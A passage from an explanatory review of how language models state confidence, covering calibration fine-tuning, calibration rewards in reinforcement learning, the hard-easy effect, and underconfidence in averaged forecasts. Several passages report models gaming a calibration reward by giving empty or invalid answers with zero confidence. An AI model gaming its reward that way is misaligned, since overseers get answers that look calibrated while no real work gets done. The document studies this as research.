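4. They fine-tuned the model to give the most common answer with the target confidence.

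Before fine-tuning, both models were overconfident and usually stated a confidence between 0.85 and 0.95. The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini after fine-tuning on a mix of three question sets.

| Question set | In the training mix? | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 |
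| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.33 | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1-mini's starting ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K is odd. An overconfident model can only have an ECE that high if it gets at least three quarters of the problems wrong, and these are grade-school math problems. The model was probably answering without working them out, so the improvement on GSM8K may be weak evidence about normal use.

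Step 3 was essential because a model often repeats the same wrong answer, so its raw consistency tends to exceed its accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to report raw consistency instead, ECE on the three datasets in the mix was 0.31, 0.40 and 0.25.

Accuracy hardly changed, as expected when the training answers are the model's own most common answers. The confidence gap never exceeds the ECE, so on the three training sets the remaining gap is at most 0.08, whether toward overconfidence or underconfidence. On the other three datasets, it could be as large as about 0.2 in either direction. TruthfulQA is the most worrying case because calibration got worse there.

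### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The targets in this kind of fine-tuning are estimates, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that a model trained to copy them can be no better than the estimates. Reinforcement learning can train a model without such targets. The model gives an answer and a confidence, a program checks the answer, and the reward depends on the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct.

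Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed the best-known version, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, then

reward = y − (c − y)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

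p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The squared difference is zero only when the stated probability c equals the true probability p, so the best policy is to state p, which gives an expected reward of p².

The reward still favors accuracy. When a model's stated confidence matches its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², which is 0.64 at p = 0.8 and 0.16 at p = 0.4. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero, so trying to answer correctly is always at least as good. The incentive to improve is weak on very hard questions, though. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A correctness-only reward would add 0.1 in either case.

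The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

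Log loss causes a similar problem even with the correctness term. The expected reward for honest confidence is then

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is below zero for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence therefore earns more than an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which the model had to predict the next of five random outcomes but could enter an invalid answer. The model trained with log loss gave the invalid answer almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier penalty was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

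On ordinary questions, the log-loss version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than RLCR. But models can game the confidence reward on practical datasets too, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports for an extension of RLCR in which the correctness reward varies with confidence.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had only been pre-trained. In one run, Damani and colleagues trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In another run, they used 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR models wrote out their reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong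 with it, and finally their confidence in it.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
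| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In the training domain, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Outside that domain, its ECE was roughly half that of the models rewarded only for correctness, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large.

The correctness-only model trained on HotpotQA was wrong on 37% of the test questions and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have reported near-certainty almost every time. The same near-certainty made it look well calibrated on a set of commonsense questions, with an ECE of only 0.09, because the questions were easy enough for it to answer 91% of them correctly.

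The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. RLCR's benefit varied by model. With OLMo-2-7B, its ECE was 0.09 against 0.38 for correctness-only training, but with the newer Qwen3-8B it was 0.23 against 0.36.

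### Other training signals

*Rewarding Doubt* uses log loss and rewards only the model's confidence, so the model has no incentive to answer wrongly. The model first writes its answer, which training treats as fixed, and then gives a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is log c if the answer is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong, where c is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1 and kept slightly away from both ends so that the penalty stays finite. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA this way, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63%.

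The training worked less well on other models. It reduced ECE from above 0.3 to 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect larger models to benefit too, but they only had enough computing power to test models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use a different target, which they call faithful calibration. Their method, RLMF, mainly trains a model's stated confidence to match its consistency across repeated samples. By this standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should say it is certain.

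RLMF also has the model predict how faithful its stated confidence is. If a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies the credit for that by between 1 and 2, with a larger multiplier for a more accurate prediction. Liu and colleagues report that this improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

Steyvers and colleagues' results from training on raw consistency suggest that a model trained only for faithfulness would probably remain overconfident. Liu and colleagues guard against this by also rewarding accuracy and ordinary calibration, and they report that training preserved both. But a model that starts out overconfident will stay overconfident if training only preserves its calibration.

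A model can also signal doubt before it has finished answering. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained one to write a warning marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure, so that other software could look something up. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so the marker earns a higher expected reward when p is below about 0.57.

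On TriviaQA, the trained model gave a warning with 72% of its wrong answers and 22.5% of its right ones, up from 47% and 4% before training. Some warnings on right answers are inevitable, since the model should give a warning when an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and about half of those answers will be right.

### Which way the remaining error goes

RLCR reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on HotpotQA, and *Rewarding Doubt* reports 0.023 on TriviaQA. In the domain they were trained on, these models have little error left to classify as overconfidence or underconfidence.

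Damani and colleagues describe the error that remains outside the training domain as overconfidence. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1, but on the unfamiliar question sets it often did.

Their results for individual question sets suggest both overconfidence and underconfidence. On the commonsense questions, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA was right 91.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.087 of that, which is the model's error rate, because a bin's confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than the share of its answers that are wrong. The rest must be underconfidence, so the confidence gap is −0.12 or lower.

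By contrast, the model was overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. It answered only 12.1% of them correctly and had an ECE of 0.34. Underconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of correct answers, so the gap between confidence and accuracy must be at least +0.09. The model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern, with a gap of −0.13 or lower on the commonsense questions and at least +0.29 on SimpleQA. Averaging ECE across question sets hides that the same reward left a single model underconfident on an easy set and overconfident on a hard one.

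The method in *Rewarding Doubt* also transferred unevenly. After training on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but went from 0.28 to 0.29 on commonsense questions. The model answered about 70% of the commonsense questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.29 could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence.

In addition to the warning marker, Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model to state its confidence, with a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Average confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.403, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrank from +0.523 to +0.045, which means the model was still slightly overconfident. They also report that ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, but the first figure can't come from the same answers as the gap of 0.523,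 because ECE is never smaller than the gap. The gap is the safer number because it follows directly from the reported averages.

They also tested the trained model on 500 questions from each of five sets. Weighting its average confidence on right and wrong answers by how often each occurred gives the gap for each set:

| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
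| MuSiQue | 14% | 0.23 | +0.09 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28% | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 0.38 | +0.02 |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| TriviaQA | 68% | 0.48 | −0.21 |

The model was overconfident on the two hardest sets, close to calibrated on the next two and clearly underconfident on the easiest. Its accuracy was 20 percentage points higher on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, but its average confidence was slightly lower.

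## Do language models underrate their answers to easy questions?

The calibration-trained models in the previous section were underconfident on the easiest question sets and overconfident on the hardest. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven general-purpose models. They registered their research plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a favorable analysis after seeing the data, but they added the comparison of easy and hard question sets only afterwards.

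The models' overall confidence gap was +9 points, but the averages for each question set are very different:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a US college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
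| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 52% | 69% | +17 |

If every question counts equally, these figures imply about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the paper's headline figures of 88% and 79%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is still 9 points.

Ten of the eleven models were underconfident on both SciQ and SAT-EN. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the least accurate on both. The most underconfident was GPT-o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which answered 98% of the SAT-EN questions correctly with an average confidence of 76%. It was also underconfident on BoolQ and the logic puzzles, and close to calibrated on the other two sets, so its overall confidence was about 4 points below its accuracy.

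Whether a model underrates its answers depends on how hard the questions are for that model. Four models solved 95% to 97% of the logic puzzles, and they ranged from 15 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident. The other seven solved 29% to 45% of the same puzzles and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points.

Difficulty can't fully explain the underconfidence. The models were more underconfident on SAT-EN than on SciQ, even though they scored slightly higher on SciQ. The question sets also differ in subject, length and answer format, any of which might affect confidence.

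### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The model is given, for example, the fact that an American man has lived to at least 25. It predicts his age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within a specified range of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The specified range indicates how difficult the question is.

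The questions don't refer to real people, so there is no actual age at death to check. The true probability comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. For each sex and age, the tables give the probability q that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. The probability that a person now aged a will die at age i is therefore

(1 − q at age a) × (1 − q at age a + 1) × … × (1 − q at age i − 1) × (q at age i).

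Adding this up over all the ages within the radius gives the probability that the guess is right. Suppose a table put the chance of dying at 16% for men aged 90, 18% at 91 and 20% at 92. For a man who has reached 90, a guess of 91 with a radius of one year would be right with probability

0.16 + 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.45,

so a calibrated model should state 45%. Most tests only reveal whether an answer was right or wrong, and a short run of luck can look like miscalibration. LifeEval avoids that problem.

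On the hardest version, with a radius of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a radius of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82, so they adjusted in the right direction but not nearly enough.

Their guesses were good. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%. They differed much more in confidence, as these six examples show:

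| Model | Average confidence | Average true probability | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The slope measures how fast the confidence gap grows as questions get harder, where difficulty is the chance that even the best possible guess would miss. A slope near 0 means confidence falls about as fast as difficulty rises. Claude Haiku 3's slope of 1.00 means it was about equally confident whether the radius was one year or twenty.

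Claude Sonnet 4 had the most negative gap of all the models on LifeEval, at −4 points. Yet on HaluEval, its confidence in the supplied answers averaged 96%, while only 52% of them were right.

Some models may have recalled the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the responses for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 but in almost none from the Claude models, so recall might explain part of the first two models' good calibration. The hard-easy pattern remained when the researchers excluded every response with any signs of recall.

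### The hard-easy effect and regression to the mean

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern in people in 1977. People are most overconfident on hard questions and become underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists now call this the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues prefer a statistical explanation to one based on motives, such as modesty about easy questions and pride about hard ones. They draw on a 1994 paper by Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu. In this account, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so a change in difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence.

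Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on the easy half of its questions and a 65% chance on the hard half, but can't tell which are which. The best it can do is state 80% every time. It is then perfectly calibrated on the whole set, since 80% of its answers are right, but it is underconfident by 15 points on the easy half and overconfident by 15 on the hard half.

Most models can partly tell easy questions from hard ones. Let m be the average chance of being right and p the chance on a particular kind of question. A model that makes the best use of a noisy signal will, in the simplest case, have an average confidence of

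m + λ(p − m)

on questions of that kind, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the signal is noisier. The confidence gap is then (1 − λ)(m − p), which is positive for questions harder than average and negative for easier ones. This is regression to the mean. A model needs no bias towards modesty to show it.

In LifeEval, λ would be about 46/82, or 0.56. The account also fits the difference between reasoning models and the others. The correlation between confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others, and the reasoning models had a much weaker hard-easy effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports similar evidence of noise from a test on a graduate economics exam. Models recognized the hardest tasks as hard, but on the rest their difficulty ratings were barely related to how often they succeeded.

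Noise can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave average confidence equal to average accuracy, and the models were overconfident on LifeEval by 7 points. Noise is also a weaker explanation when the question states its own difficulty, because a phrase like "within 1 year" gives a model the information it needs to lower its confidence.

Underconfidence on easy questions still matters to some users even if noise explains it entirely. Someone who asks a model only easy questions gets answers that are right more often than the model's stated confidence indicates, and its overconfidence on other people's hard questions doesn't correct that mismatch.

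### How a high score limits overconfidence

A second mechanism is that confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is always right can only be calibrated or underconfident. A model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most 3 percentage points but underconfident by up to 97.

Models can become underconfident on a fixed test when their accuracy rises but the way they state their confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model averages 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. A successor with the same average confidence that is right 97% of the time is underconfident by 7 points. This can happen without developers making the successor more cautious, if they don't raise its confidence along with its accuracy.

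The 100% ceiling on confidence explains why large positive gaps between confidence and accuracy disappear on easy tests, but it doesn't force models to be underconfident by much. DeepSeek-R1 solved 95.3% of the logic puzzles with an average confidence of 99.7%, which is nearly the maximum possible overconfidence at that accuracy. GPT-o3 could have stated 98% on the SAT questions instead of 76%, so its gap of −22 points needs another cause.

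The study by Michael and colleagues can't identify that cause. It compares finished reasoning and chat models that differ in size, age and developer as well as in training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any training step. Training on questions harder than those in the test could also produce the same pattern. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Newer models

Results from 2026 are patchier. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several recent models an easy quiz about reading charts and a harder task that required combining facts from financial documents. In one version of the document task, the model had only the files it needed. In the other, they were buried among irrelevant ones. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the published results give these averages:

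| Model | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Chart quiz | 97% | 89% | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents, needed files only | 89% | 92% | +2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents, buried | 81% | 88% | +8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Chart quiz | 97% | 98% | +1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Documents, needed files only | 83% | 98% | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Documents, buried | 79% | 98% | +19 |

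Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence didn't change much from task to task. Fable 5 stayed near 90%, so it was underconfident on the quiz and overconfident on the buried documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed near 98%, which was about right for the quiz and much too high for the documents. On the quiz, Qwen3.8-Max and Grok-4.6 were also underconfident, by 6 and 5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by 13.

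The quiz had only 34 questions, each in three variants. The overconfidence on the documents may be somewhat overstated, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When Sánchez allowed for such equivalents, 46 of nearly 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right. That is enough to eliminate Fable 5's 2-point gap, but not GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap.

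Models can also be underconfident when their accuracy is well below 100%. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions of four types. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly and was underconfident on all four types. Its ECE was 0.069, so its average underconfidence was at most about 7 percentage points. It tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the best Brier score.

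One of the four question types goes against the hard-easy effect. These questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt explained that 25% meant a random guess among the four options, and the stronger models mostly stated a confidence of about 25%. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, they were right far more often than that. Perhaps the wording of the options gave away more than the question writer intended. The sample was fairly small, at 50 questions.

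The largest gap for a recent model comes from weaker evidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 made 94% of the matches correctly with 67% confidence, a gap of −27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was calibrated on average, while Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 were overconfident by 38 and 65 points. But all of Fable 5's 36 sessions used the same three answers. A model that settles on one way of matching them will be right or wrong nearly every time, so the 94% doesn't show how often Fable 5 would be right about other writers, and 67% confidence may have been reasonable.

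### Predicting success on long tasks

Agents working on long tasks have mostly overrated their chances of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a solution, then a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate was 73%, and 35% of its solutions passed. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

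The one exception came when the reviewing agent saw Claude's work three quarters of the way through. Its average estimate of the chance of success was 17%, which was 10 points too low. The estimates had fallen from 58% at the first checkpoint, both on tasks that later succeeded and on those that failed. Kaddour and colleagues call this decline "cold feet". As its estimates fell, the model went from overconfident to underconfident but didn't get much better at identifying failures.

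By contrast, the largest underconfidence in any of these studies occurred on CORE-Bench, a test that is now easy for agents. An agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on a corrected version of the test and asked the models for their confidence at the end of each run. The models passed 93% of the runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, a gap of −61 points.

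The ceiling explains why the gap couldn't be above +7, but not why it was −61. The hard-easy effect doesn't explain the −61 either, because if confidence merely responded too weakly to difficulty, it would still be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones. Instead, agents reported 32% confidence on a test they nearly always passed, while GPT-5.2 Codex reported 73% on programming tasks it usually failed.

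Nadgir and colleagues found a more likely cause, which is that confidence tracked the number of error messages the agent had met. That number had no relation to whether the agent succeeded. An agent that runs unfamiliar code will hit many errors and fix them, and these models may have counted each one as a sign of failure. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so raising it uniformly would correct the average but wouldn't help anyone decide which runs to check. All the figures depend on a single follow-up prompt, and stated confidence is sensitive to wording.

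Forecasts about other aspects of a task err in both directions. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), a research agent had to state a range for the score its next piece of code would get. The actual score fell within that range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the agent. Most of the scores outside the range were below it, which means the agent was too optimistic, and its ranges didn't become more accurate as a run went on.

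In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), three recent models usually overestimated how long tasks would take them. The study asked each model to forecast its time on 222 tasks, then timed separate runs. The forecast was too long for 83% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% with GPT-6 Astra and 63% with Claude Fable 5.1. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. But a model can expect a task to take an hour and still be certain of finishing it, so these forecasts aren't evidence of underconfidence about success.

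### Doubt that models express unprompted

Nearly all of these studies asked models to state their confidence as a number. Most users never ask for one, so they see only the doubt a model puts into words. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined how five open models worded their answers to 142 factual questions. Each question was asked in two forms, one complete and one with a key detail removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

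The raters found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers (about 390) and a hedge in 11.1% of the right ones (about 70). Unhedged wrong answers were therefore more than five times as common as hedged right ones. The raters counted answers with weaker qualifiers, such as "likely", as unhedged, so not all of the unhedged answers were free of doubt.

Even the hedges on right answers are poor evidence of underconfidence. Only 36% of all hedged answers were right, compared with 60% of unhedged ones, so the hedging was justified, although the models hedged too rarely.

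These results don't contradict the finding of underconfidence on easy questions, because most of the questions weren't easy for these models. Even with the complete wording, 39% of their answers were wrong. The error rate was 18% on the trivia questions and 45% on a set designed around common misconceptions. Sadi and colleagues also measured whether answers contained a hedge, which doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. A model that is right 98% of the time and would state 76% confidence if asked might still answer without a hedge, so the reader wouldn't see its underconfidence.

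## Why do language models pull forecasts towards the middle?

Most of the questions in the previous section had settled answers. Forecasting questions don't have them yet, and a model usually gives the probability that an event will happen. A forecast of 8% therefore means 92% confidence that the event won't happen. Underconfident forecasts are too close to 50%, so events forecast at 80% happen more than 80% of the time and events forecast at 20% happen less than 20% of the time.

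Some forecasting systems pull their forecasts towards the middle, and their developers have usually blamed post-training. Part of the effect may come from averaging several forecasts, though, and many individual models make forecasts that are too extreme.

### Early signs of hedging

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first automated systems to come close to the accuracy of human crowds. The system searched for news, had two versions of GPT-4 reason about the question, and combined six forecasts into one. On 914 questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

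The forecasting system built by Halawi and colleagues rarely gave low probabilities. It did better than the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70% (a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246 on the validation questions, where lower is better), but worse when the crowd was nearly certain. The researchers suggested that safety training had taught the model to hedge. They gave an example but didn't compare the model before and after safety training.

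A model that makes few extreme forecasts isn't necessarily underconfident, because a middling forecast may be the right one given the information it has. Suppose the crowd has read that a vote was cancelled and gives it a 2% chance of passing, while a model without that news gives it 40%. If the model is calibrated, it has worse information than the crowd or infers too little from what it has, and pushing its forecasts towards 0% or 100% would make them worse.

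Halawi and colleagues' calibration curve is better evidence. Events that their system forecast near 0 happened less often than forecast, and events it forecast near 1 happened more often. But the effect was small. They described the system as well calibrated, and standard recalibration methods didn't improve its score.

The system's design could also have caused this underconfidence. Its final forecast was a trimmed mean, and averaging can make forecasts underconfident, as explained below. One of the two models had also been trained on forecasts made less extreme. To prevent overconfidence, Halawi and colleagues kept only training forecasts within 15 percentage points of the crowd's, then averaged each with the crowd's. For example, if a forecast of 5% had beaten the crowd's 15%, the model was trained to forecast 10%.

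*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) found a different bias in other models of the time, which tended to guess that most events wouldn't happen. This bias pulls forecasts towards 0%, so forecasts already below 50% move further from the middle.

### Extremising the AIA Forecaster

The strongest case for hedging comes from Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report from a lab at the investment firm Bridgewater. Their system works in four steps:

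1. Ten agents, normally built on OpenAI's o3, search the news independently and each produce a forecast.
2. A supervisor agent identifies disagreements between them and runs further searches to resolve them.
3. The system uses the supervisor's forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in its change, and otherwise takes the mean of the ten.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

The last step extremises the forecast using the log-odds formula described earlier, with a = √3, or about 1.73. Alur and colleagues took this value from a 2022 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts, to avoid having to fit it to their test questions.

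For a forecast of 0.70, the odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Raising them to the power 1.73 gives 4.34, which converts back to a probability of 4.34/5.34, or about 0.81. The Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.04 if the event happens and rises from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. The change therefore lowers the average score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the old and new forecasts.

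Extremising the mean of the ten forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on a set of July 2024 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. This is good evidence that the averaged forecasts were underconfident on these questions, since extremising would have raised the score if they had been calibrated.

Alur and colleagues think the hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. They say a model may give an event a 60% chance when the true probability is 85%. That would be much more hedging than their own correction allows for, since with a = 1.73 it raises a forecast of 73% to 85%.

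They also reproduce parts of o3's written reasoning. When asked whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, o3 lowered its forecast from 62% to 60%, citing risks such as a central bank announcement. When asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, it went from 98% to 97% to allow for "low-but-non-zero unknowns". Both forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

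These cuts are visible hedging, but they are small. Undoing them would take an a of about 1.21 for the bond forecast and 1.12 for the swimming one. They also were not clearly mistakes, since o3 put the historical rate for the bonds at 61%, and the swimming forecast covered the month of the Paris Olympics, where a swimmer was more likely than usual to break the record. If hedging caused most of the underconfidence, either the initial estimates were already hedged or the hedging was much larger on other questions.

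Alur and colleagues also extremised the forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The superforecasters scored best at a = 1.72, almost exactly the value used for the AI system. The AI system would have scored best at 2.27, which turns 0.70 into 0.87. Extremising helped both, so the improvement alone isn't evidence of a fault peculiar to language models. But the AI system's higher best value suggests that it was more underconfident than the superforecasters, at least on these questions.

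The comparison also matters for claims that AI has overtaken people. The mean of the ten AI forecasts scored worse than the superforecasters' median (0.1140 against 0.1110) before extremising and better afterwards, although the difference afterwards wasn't statistically significant. Alur and colleagues report that their system stayed ahead when both sides were extremised. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*, a survey of the field, describes an earlier system that scored 0.0999 against the crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's, but nobody had made the same adjustment to the human forecasts.

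The best correction also depends on the questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to the older questions that Halawi and colleagues had collected, the score fell only to 0.1104, a little over half as much as it fell with √3.

### How averaging creates underconfidence

Both systems average several forecasts, and averaging can produce underconfidence even if every forecast is calibrated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two calibrated forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of either 70% or 30%.

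Two independent pieces of evidence pointing the same way are stronger than one. If each alone supports a forecast of 70%, starting from even odds, the combined odds are (7/3) × (7/3) = 5.44, or a probability of 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70%, which is 14 points too low. If both forecasts are 30%, the average is 14 points too high. If one is 70% and the other is 30%, the evidence cancels and the average of 50% is correct.

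This happens with no hedging by anyone, and it produces the same pattern of Brier scores as the AIA Forecaster:

| Forecast | AIA Forecaster | Two calibrated forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.1182 | 0.210 |
| Mean | 0.1140 | 0.193 |
| Mean, extremised with a = 1.73 | 0.1076 | 0.182 |

Averaging improves the score because it uses more evidence, and extremising improves it again because the mean is less extreme than the combined evidence justifies. In this example, a = 2 would be exactly right.

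The result is general. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the mean of several forecasts. Draw the best-fitting straight line that predicts Y from m. If m were calibrated, the slope would be 1. Calibration also means that the covariance of each single forecast with Y equals that forecast's variance, so the slope for the mean is

slope = Cov(m, Y) / Var(m) = (average variance of the single forecasts) / (variance of their mean).

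Averaging reduces variance whenever the forecasts differ, so the slope is above 1 and the outcomes vary more than the mean forecast does. In the example, the slope is 0.04/0.0232, or 1.72. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that the average of calibrated forecasts that differ is never calibrated. Rahul Rahaman and Alexandre Thiery later studied the same problem in averages of neural networks.

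Averaging pulls forecasts towards the overall rate at which events happen, which may not be 50%. If only 10% of events happen, a mean forecast of 20% may be too low because averaging has pulled it towards 10%. Extremising would lower it further, because the formula always moves forecasts away from 50%.

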